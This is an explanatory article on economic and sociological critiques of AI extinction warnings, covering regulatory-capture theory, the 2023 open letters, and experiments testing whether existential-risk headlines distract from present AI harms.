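# Who gains from warnings of AI extinction: economic and social-science critiques of existential-risk framing

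## The criticism and the ideas behind it

People who use existential-risk framing present artificial intelligence (AI) chiefly as a possible cause of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of human control, and set priorities accordingly. They include computer scientists, philosophers, the heads of several companies that train the most capable models, and donors in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published the best-known version of the framing, a one-sentence statement, signed by prominent researchers, that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

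People who issue such warnings think that if the technology keeps improving, someone will eventually build autonomous systems that people cannot control. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that they also worry that nobody yet knows how to keep the goals of such systems compatible with human ones. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) argue that safety methods may take longer to develop than the dangerous systems themselves, so uncertainty about when those systems will arrive is no reason to wait. They liken waiting to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning.

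Some economists, sociologists and AI researchers object to warnings of AI extinction for reasons other than the accuracy of the forecast. They argue that the warnings themselves do harm and benefit certain groups, and that these effects deserve attention whether or not the danger is real.

### What the critics claim

Critics often pack several complaints into one sentence, though each needs different evidence.

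The most common criticism is that attention to extinction distracts from damage that AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud, exploited labour and strain on power and water supplies. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the fullest argument for this. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what to worry about. Rules written with a rogue superintelligence in mind may also suit other problems badly. A ban on the open release of models, for instance, could make AI less transparent and help monopolies. These arguments give reasons to expect distraction but no measurements of it. Richards and colleagues grant that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers and the public to AI safety, so the total amount of attention may grow. Ambartsoumean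 and Yampolskiy deny that work on extinction risk competes with work on present harms, because the two share many technical problems.

Another criticism is that treating the danger as exotic and technical gives the people who claim to understand it more influence over decisions. Bristow and colleagues report that critics describe these people as a homogeneous group, mostly highly educated white men from affluent and secular backgrounds, whose view of humanity's general interest reflects their own lives. Attendance lists, advisory posts and drafts of laws can provide evidence for or against this claim, which could be true even if the warnings drew no attention away from present harms.

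Another criticism is that warnings of extinction help sell AI. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the training company DeepLearning.AI, summarized the sales argument in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in the company's newsletter, The Batch. He wrote that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) notes that investors backed OpenAI in April 2025 with up to $40 billion, at a valuation of $300 billion, although researchers had no agreed definition of the general intelligence the company was promising. Grand claims and large investment went together in this case, but the funding round doesn't show how much of the investment was due to fear, hope or ChatGPT's sales.

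Ng also makes the more personal charge that people gain status by warning of the danger. He argues that fear is an easy way to get attention and lets companies and legislators present themselves as rescuers. Ng says he has watched people start with mild statements, receive praise and grow more alarmist, then keep going because they wanted to stay consistent. This is one man's observation of colleagues, without data, and a well-known sceptic can gain attention in the same way.

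Bristow and colleagues have drawn up a compact list of what technology companies are supposed to get out of talk about existential risk:

- better public relations, because the danger implies a powerful and sophisticated product;
- influence over policy for company executives and technologists;
- burdensome rules that hold back competitors and lock in the advantages of large firms;
- the appearance of asking for regulation, while "lesser" technologies escape it;
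- relief from pressing legal and ethical questions about copyright and surveillance;
- easier recruitment, because the work sounds important;
- more investment, because the talk supports the belief that AI will be extremely powerful.

The paper adds that media companies also benefit, because predictions of doom are dramatic and audiences tend to think pessimists are smarter than optimists. It states all these benefits as fact but measures none of them, and elsewhere it lists whether AI companies benefit from such talk as a point of disagreement. The benefits are best read as hypotheses, and some of them conflict. A company that gains publicity by warning of extinction may also frighten legislators into passing strict rules that hurt it.

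### Promises, fears and the people who repeat them

Several of these claims rest on the sociology of expectations, the study of how promises and fears about a technology attract money, allies and rules before the technology has proved itself. It is part of science and technology studies, which examines how knowledge and technology are made and who is believed. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) presented the approach in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, had already applied it to the transplanting of animal organs into people.

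In the early 1990s, new methods of gene transfer seemed about to produce pig organs that a human immune system would accept. One British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. Researchers then found further immune barriers, and by the time Brown and Michael interviewed those involved, most of them thought the early promises had been naive. One biotechnology researcher blamed the need to raise funds, saying "the pressure is to hype". Brown and Michael explain that little restrains such promises because an entrepreneur can profit at once from a rising share price, while investors, patients and public policymakers face the disappointment later.

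The method deliberately leaves aside whether a forecast will come true. It also treats doubt as an influence on which research gets support. A scientist who tells colleagues that stem cells will run into the same problems as pig organs makes it harder for stem-cell research to find backers, whatever the scientist intends. Anyone who applies the method to AI should therefore study the people who dismiss the alarm as well as those who raise it.

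Belsunces Gonçalves extends the idea to AI and calls the result "deep hype". Deep hype places a transformation of civilisation in an undefined future, whereas ordinary hype comes with a date by which the product must work. Nobody can check a prediction with no date, so attention and investment can continue for years. On this account, the promise of salvation and the threat of catastrophe both make the technology seem urgent and unavoidable. The argument relies on the premise that artificial general intelligence is not technically feasible. Sociology cannot establish that, and the progress of AI since the paper appeared has made it harder to believe.

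Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the more polemical term *criti-hype* in a 2021 essay. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers claim, defines it as criticism that both needs and feeds the hype of the technology it attacks. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* names social media and genetics as other favourite subjects of criti-hype. For example, a campaigner who warns that clinics will soon breed a caste of gene-edited geniuses has accepted the most optimistic geneticist's sales pitch and disagrees only about whether the result would be good. Brown describes scholars of biotechnology as thrown back and forth between "awe and loathing" in much this way.

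The practical worry is that criti-hype produces bad rules. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* gives the example of software sold as able to detect emotions. A rule that restricted only its use on protesters would leave job applicants unprotected. It would also support the makers' claim that the software works, which could speed its spread into other fields.

Vinsel was aiming at critics, including academic ones. According to *Start Where the Pain Is*, a post on the website of NEPC, an education-policy centre at the University of Colorado, he complained in 2024 that scholars who denounce technological harm often study fashionable inventions that few people use yet and that are not causing present harm. The term "criti-hype" also assumes that claims about the technology are inflated. Someone who repeats an accurate claim about a dangerous product is giving a warning, so nobody can justify the charge of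 criti-hype without first answering the technical question of whether the claim is accurate.

### Rules and who profits from them

Economists approach the subject through the history of regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, and that the rules work mainly for its benefit. He reasoned that an industry with political power seeks rules that keep newcomers out, rather than cash, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

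Stigler's most careful example is the limits American states put on truck weights when trucks began to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the train, but 14,000 pounds on a truck that served only one. Stigler compared the states' limits in the early 1930s and found that they were looser where the average rail haul was long (so trucks threatened the railways less), where farmers owned many trucks, and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones.

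Later writers call this *regulatory capture*, meaning that a regulator or a rule comes to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase. A fiftieth-anniversary assessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's main weakness, with the sentence about acquired regulation as the main example. People who apply the theory to AI also tend to leave out Stigler's evidence that small firms usually have more weight in politics than in the market. When the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Under Stigler's theory, therefore, a rule will not necessarily suit the biggest companies.

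In 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a related strategy, *raising rivals' costs*, in which a firm supports a rule that is costly to it because the rule costs its competitors more. The strategy can work even if the regulator is honest. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a Conversable Economist blog post on the work of the economist Sam Peltzman, gives two examples. American law requires proof that a new drug is safe and effective, which established manufacturers can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their administrative costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. How much a large firm gains depends on how fast compliance costs rise with a firm's size.

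Neither example shows that the large firms asked for the rule. A sensible law can burden firms unequally as a side effect, so showing that they lobbied for it requires separate evidence. But a company can't refute the charge by pointing out that the rule is expensive for it too, because the strategy involves accepting that expense.

Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, supplied the most quotable of these ideas in 1983. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, he recalls reviewing proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s and being surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of a costly rule. His explanation takes its name from laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because their legal competitors have to shut. The Baptists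 give legislators a public reason to act, and the bootleggers get the business, without the two groups ever having to meet.

In the AI version, the Baptists are campaigners against extinction, and the bootleggers are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time. The developers' profit is not evidence about whether the extinction risk is real, just as a bootlegger's profit is not evidence about whether drink ruins families. Opponents of a rule can form the same sort of coalition, with believers in open research providing the principle and investors in unregulated firms providing the money.

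### One suspicion, opposite policies

People who suspect that extinction talk serves its speakers want very different things from government. Belsunces Gonçalves, writing from the left, objects to private power, arguing that venture capitalists and technology executives use an imagined future to escape democratic control and that the remedy is more public authority over them. The same paper treats both Sam Altman of OpenAI, who warned the US Senate about the dangers of advanced AI, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who has written that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, as part of a single anti-democratic programme. This is a weakness, because if calling for rules and opposing them both serve the programme, it is hard to say what a technology executive could do that would count as evidence against the theory.

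Richards and colleagues argue that regulation and research should prioritize surveillance, manipulation, military misuse and the effect of AI on workers. They would let some research on extinction continue, and object only to ranking the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Three of the four work at universities in Montreal. The fourth, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president of Google, which would benefit if governments declined to control advanced AI research as they control nuclear weapons. The essay argues against such controls.

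Ng makes a free-market version of the criticism. He sees the victims as start-ups and developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and he wants to keep compliance burdens off them. He declares a strong preference for open source, but the letter does not mention that he runs a fund that invests in young AI companies. A left-wing critic could therefore agree with Ng about fearmongering but take the opposite side on a bill.

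### Why a motive does not settle the matter

Showing that someone profits from a warning does not show whether the warning is true. Locksmiths gain when people fear burglars, and burglars exist. Ng accepts this after listing the incentives for doomsaying, because any one person's motives are hard to guess and policies are better argued on their merits. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy likewise decline to say whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive, but their introduction promises to reveal the critics' motivations implicitly, so the temptation to argue from motives is evidently strong on both sides.

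Motive still matters when the listener has only the speaker's word to go on, and Bayes's rule shows how much. After a warning, the odds that a danger is real equal the odds before it, multiplied by the chance that this speaker would warn if the danger were real and divided by the chance that the speaker would warn if it were not. In an invented example, a listener begins by thinking a danger 10 per cent likely. If a speaker with nothing to gain would warn nine times in ten when the danger is real and one time in ten when it is not, that speaker's warning raises the listener's estimate to 50 per cent. If a speaker who profits from alarm would warn nine times in ten when the danger is real and eight times in ten when it is not, the warning raises the estimate only to 11 per cent. The profit motive removes nearly all of the warning's value as evidence, but it does not make the danger less likely.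 Reassurance from someone who would lose money under a new rule deserves the same discount, and a statement against the speaker's own interest deserves extra weight.

A self-interested warning needs less discounting when outsiders can check it for themselves. Anyone with the skill can test a reported flaw in a piece of software. But no one can test a prediction of human extinction by experiment, and much of the evidence about the newest models is held by the companies that built them. Brown and Michael, drawing on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, add that people who produce knowledge know its uncertainties at first hand, while those who only use it tend to be more confident. The head of an AI company, like a scientist with a company, moves between the two positions, cautious in the laboratory and certain in front of investors, often without feeling any contradiction.

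Effects are easier to establish than motives. Bristow and colleagues observe that well-meaning academics and campaigners may promote corporate interests without intending to, and a cynic's warning may equally lead to a good law. So the useful questions about any particular alarm concern things that leave a record:

1. Who spoke, and who paid or employed them?
2. What did they ask for?
3. Who gained or lost, among those who dismissed the alarm as well as those who raised it?
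4. What happened to policy on present harms?

The second question matters because the economists' theories apply only where there is a rule to examine. A general plea for caution raises nobody's costs, but a licence requirement might, and an exemption for small firms might lower theirs. The third needs a comparison, since a company's value might have risen without the warning. The fourth is the hardest to answer. If a bill on facial recognition fails in a year of extinction headlines, the cause may be the headlines or police opposition, or the bill might have failed in any year.

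## The 2023 open letters and the claim that they distract

Critics made the distraction argument mostly in reply to two open letters, the pause letter and the extinction statement, which two non-profit groups published about two months apart in the spring of 2023. Only the pause letter contained a specific demand, which would have cost a particular company money, though people often remember the two as a single warning.

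### A pause and a single sentence

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public model. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules. They also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic media, audits, liability for harm from AI and public money for safety research. The word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the letter. The signatories asked whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart,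 obsolete and replace us", but in the same paragraph they asked about propaganda and job losses.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of the image-generation company Stability AI and Connor Leahy of the AI laboratory Conjecture. The total has since reached 31,810. Pranksters also added the names of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and President Xi Jinping of China to the early list, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff blamed the fake signatures on a leak of the letter before its planned release. They said they had written the text themselves after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads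 of several campaign groups, and that everyone else saw it only when asked to sign.

A ban on training anything stronger than GPT-4 would have bound OpenAI first. Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineer, argued in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that other companies, many of them employers of signatories, would have had six months to catch up. Mostaque and Leahy ran AI companies. Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI and left on poor terms in 2018, announced a rival company, xAI, in July 2023. The Musk Foundation had also given the institute about $4.2 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. This looks like an attempt to raise a rival's costs, although, unusually, the trailing firms would have been holding back the leader. But the institute also counted more than 1,500 professors among the signatories, few of whom can have had a model to sell. No laboratory paused, so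 the supposed beneficiaries gained nothing from the demand itself.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text would show experts how many of their colleagues shared the concern. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Microsoft and Google executives, and notes that no leader of Meta had signed.

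Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the one-sentence statement but had not signed the pause letter. This need not imply bad faith, since many people who fear a technology also think a six-month halt would be useless. But signing the statement did not commit them to a rule, a budget or a delay. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the statement on the website of the research group fast.ai, makes the sharpest version of this complaint. It argues that if industry leaders believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres and handed everything to governments. The challenge is fair to anyone who thinks the danger is imminent, but has less force against signatories who expect it to come from systems that nobody has built yet. The fast.ai writers thought that was probably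 most of them.

If the signatories gained anything from such a general plea, it was attention, respectability or invitations to advise governments. These are harder to trace than a subsidy or a licence.

### The replies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had opened its list of supporting research with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four objected. Mitchell, by then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said in the Reuters article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI". She added that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people did not have.

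On 31 March the four published a joint reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which Gebru had founded. They welcomed some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But they argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" draws attention to imagined dangers and makes chatbots seem more capable and more independent than they are, which shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines. They wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and model designs, and holding companies accountable for their products' output. They also wanted a say for the people AI already affects, such as migrants at automated borders, artists whose work companies have copied and workers traumatised by filtering chatbot output.

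The four critics went too far in writing that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter called for liability for AI-caused harm, which would help someone whom a chatbot defames today, and for watermarks, which bear directly on the spread of synthetic media that the four complained about. But it did not address data taken without permission or the treatment of the workers who clean it. The Future of Life Institute replied on the same day that discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and environmental damage all deserved work. Its staff pointed to their support for the EU AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI, and denied that present harms and longer-term risks were mutually exclusive.

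Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, broadened the criticism in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed harms including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. They accused corporate laboratories of producing pseudoscientific reports that direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. They cited as a result the promises that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which were voluntary and, in their view, toothless. The government did settle for promises, but Hanna and Bender did not show that it would have passed binding rules on wage theft or housing if nobody had mentioned extinction. They also compared chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls with no ability to reason. That claim has become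 hard to defend, but harms such as wrongful arrests from faulty face matches are no less serious if chatbots can reason.

In a June 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* also told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, and compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find two main complaints in the editorial. One is that doomsday talk encourages nations to race each other, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. The other is that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

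The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought it reckless of *Nature*'s editors to dismiss the warnings. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) starts from a rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold would damage its seals. NASA's managers had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the actual risk nearer one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, which Price suggests as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk from AI that could end the species. He concludes that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the warnings with anything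 like that confidence.

Price's rule is a good answer to people who want extinction off the agenda altogether, but it doesn't show where attention and money have already gone. Price grants that both are finite and would devote them to the two kinds of risk together, because regulators have to deal with both. That summer, the AI safety researchers Brauner and Chan (2023) took a similar position in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, arguing that the danger of catastrophe was no reason to stop talking about present harms. Very few people on either side had investigated whether, in practice, concern about one kind of risk reduces concern about the other.

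### The argument in steps

Essays for newspapers and magazines seldom explain how one concern pushes out another. Swoboda and colleagues therefore rebuilt the reasoning from the *Nature* editorial, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad and news reports about critics such as Gebru. They call the result the Distraction Argument:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects.
   - Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
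   - Technology executives dominate public debate on AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on possible future developments.
2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from addressing those harms.

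The conclusion follows if the premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

Funding for generative AI rose to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, because it both attracted investors and made people worry about where the technology was heading. They add that extra money could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. Their explanation is a reasonable reply to critics who merely assert a causal link between fear and investment, but it does not show that fear contributed nothing.

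They respond to the point about executives by saying that rich companies have always had a large voice in policy, and that tobacco and energy companies used it to play down risks. They accept that lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but blame the profit motive rather than the extinction debate. The comparison with tobacco helps their argument less than they suppose. If companies normally deny that their products are dangerous, critics still want to know why AI executives say the opposite.

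Their evidence on how companies frame the debate is the weakest. They cite Sundar Pichai of Google, who in February 2024 called biased images from the Gemini model unacceptable while the company took the feature offline. They also cite employees who complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks. They infer from this that OpenAI would rather suppress talk of every harm than use distant ones as a distraction. But a company can keep its own employees quiet while its chief executive signs a public statement about extinction.

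Warnings of extinction do not seem to have distracted Governor Gavin Newsom of California or President Biden from AI's current problems. In 2024, Newsom signed several laws on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and the loss of jobs.

Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because attention is not always fixed, and a frightening possibility may lead people to examine the whole technology more closely. They allow for some trade-offs. For example, removing prejudiced text from training data is a sensible response to discrimination, but someone worried about a rogue system might consider it useless.

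Two things weaken their reply. They make the argument easier to defeat by combining four effects into a single premise, which fails if any one of them is missing. A critic needs only one effect to make the argument, and could drop the claim about investment while keeping the claim about who gets to speak. Risto Uuk, the second author, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The paper discloses this affiliation, and its reasoning has to be judged on its merits, but a reader who discounts what executives say because of their interests should discount this paper somewhat too.

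### Laws, grants and searches in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues base their claim that attention to present harms held up or grew on a check that Grunewald carried out at the end of 2023. The check covers policy, philanthropy, internet searches and the social media following of prominent critics, and uses environmentalism as a parallel. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics.

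Biden's order covered bias, fraud, deception, privacy and displaced workers, which suggests that extinction had not crowded out other subjects in Washington. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased systems, called the order comprehensive. Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, election interference and the labelling of AI content. However, introducing a bill takes little effort and is weak evidence that Congress would have passed it.

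The grants are more persuasive evidence, because a foundation that gives money to one group cannot give the same money to another. The Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. It gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over what period. The critics' organisations did not lack funders in the months after the letters. The grants also show that DAIR, like the groups it criticises, depends on donors who care about its subject, so it has a stake in which dangers donors take seriously.

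Grunewald's analysis of Google searches from January 2022 onwards is more elaborate but less reliable. It models interest in a present harm as depending on interest in extinction, interest in AI generally and other, unmeasured influences. In the model, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series normally varies) in interest in extinction raised searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for Bender by 0.4. It lowered searches for copyright by 0.3 and searches for AI ethics by 0.1, and the margins of error for both falls exclude zero. Most of the other estimates were indistinguishable from zero.

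Defenders of the letters usually give those two negative results too little notice. But total searches for AI ethics and for copyright rose by at least one standard deviation after the letters, and people search for copyright for many reasons unconnected with AI. The analysis also assumes that the unmeasured influences are independent of one another, which is unlikely when a single product launch can set off a dozen news stories. Grunewald concedes that the model is inaccurate and the evidence weak.

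Critics gained Twitter followers faster during the alarm over AI extinction than before it, with sudden jumps for Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan. Disputing a famous claim can evidently make a person better known, as Ng said making one can.

ChatGPT made every question about AI more prominent in 2023, which complicates all these measures. Grants and searches related to present harms could have grown a good deal and still ended up lower than they would have been without the letters. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, and the check ended about half a year after the extinction statement. It is good evidence against a sudden collapse in concern for present harms, but a slow drift of money and talent would not have shown up yet.

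### Three experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the argument on individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports the results. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses before each study, which prevents researchers from choosing a hypothesis after seeing the results.

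One group of participants read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures. *Capability* was how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem. *Likelihood* was how probable they thought the outcome was within ten years, and *impact* was how significant they thought it would be if it happened. Hoes and Gilardi added likelihood and impact in the second study because they realised that the capability question might mix the two up.

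The headlines about existential threats did make people take those threats more seriously. On a five-point scale, they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The distraction argument, though, is about what the same headlines do to the ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p |
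|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. If all 69 effects were really zero, three or four would still fall below 0.05 by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards to account for the number of tests. After the adjustment, the only clearly significant change in the table is that reading about existential threats in Study 1 made people rate AI as *more* capable of causing immediate harm,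 which goes against the distraction argument.

The awkward result is from Study 2, where the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42. The fall was highly significant before the adjustment, but afterwards its p-value was 0.001 above the customary threshold. A fall is also what we would expect if the distraction argument were right, since people who have just read about human extinction might well find a biased hiring program less important. The fall was only about a twentieth of the scale, but most of the effects in these experiments were also small.

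Study 3 did not reproduce the fall in Study 2. Its estimate was a rise of 0.11, and the reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. That rules out a fall as large as 0.42 among those participants, but not one of 0.1. The two studies also differed in design. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one statement from each category, whereas the Americans in Study 3 rated every statement. Someone who sees biased hiring, fake news and extinction on the same screen may judge each of them differently from someone who sees only one. The fall in Study 2 was most likely a fluke, partly or wholly, though a small effect that depends on how the question is put remains possible.

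The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say only that they find no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. Even so, they tested for the effect several times across three large experiments and found it once. In every group of Study 3, participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Anyone who claims that frightening headlines make ordinary readers stop caring about discrimination or lost jobs has to explain these findings.

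The experiments have limits that matter for the wider argument. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, which may not have the same effect as a year of news coverage. By 2024 many of them, including those in the control group, had probably already seen extinction warnings. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for ideology and gender, but paid online survey respondents are not representative of the public. Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms, which is odd if they were picturing human extinction, so they may not have taken the scenario literally.

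### Which warnings move people to act

People can worry about a danger without doing anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

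The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Respondents therefore could not rate every message highly, as they can on an ordinary rating scale. A message scores well if respondents often pick it as the most compelling and seldom as the least.

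Messages about jobs ranked first, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk had the lowest average score of the six themes. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. The others work for Blue State, a consultancy, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The researchers want stronger regulation and believe that AI could cause human extinction. Their finding is inconvenient for people who have spent years spreading that message, which makes it a little more credible. But it also supports the strategy they recommend, which is to win public support by focusing on jobs and children, then use that support to secure audits, liability rules and safety tests that would also reduce catastrophic risks. Attention to present harms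 would then help build support for policies against extinction, the reverse of what the distraction argument predicts. A campaigner against wage theft might still object to having that issue used to advance someone else's cause.

The test ranks messages against one another, so it does not show that the extinction messages had no effect. It also records what people said would move them, and three messages are a small sample of what could be said on a theme. One message about an AI therapist, for instance, sharply lowered the average for mental health.

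Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the May 2023 statement but remained very low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. If so few people looked up the extinction warnings, they can hardly have crowded out the public's other concerns.

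### Editors, funders and legislators

This evidence does not settle whether the warnings distracted people whose decisions matter more than a survey respondent's. Participants in the experiments could rate both kinds of risk highly, but editors, foundations and parliamentary committees have to choose, because they work under the limits that Richards and colleagues described. A few hundred officials, donors and editors could change their priorities without visibly affecting the results from a sample of 10,800.

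Public opinion might restrain them if voters cared enough, but voters rank AI low among national problems. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that elites and institutions largely determine policy on such subjects. A warning that does not worry most of the public could still persuade a minister or a donor. It could also persuade investors, the audience that concerns the economist Daron Acemoglu.

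Studies of media content offer only partial evidence of distraction. Hoes and Gilardi cite work by Roe and Perkins, who found that alarmist coverage of AI in British headlines often took up themes of existential risk. To show distraction, a researcher would also need to know what editors would have printed instead, perhaps by following reporters who covered facial recognition before the letters and checking what they wrote about afterwards. Researchers could study hearings and regulators' staff time in the same way. Votes and laws from 2026 offer a more direct test of whether legislators were distracted than anything available in 2023.

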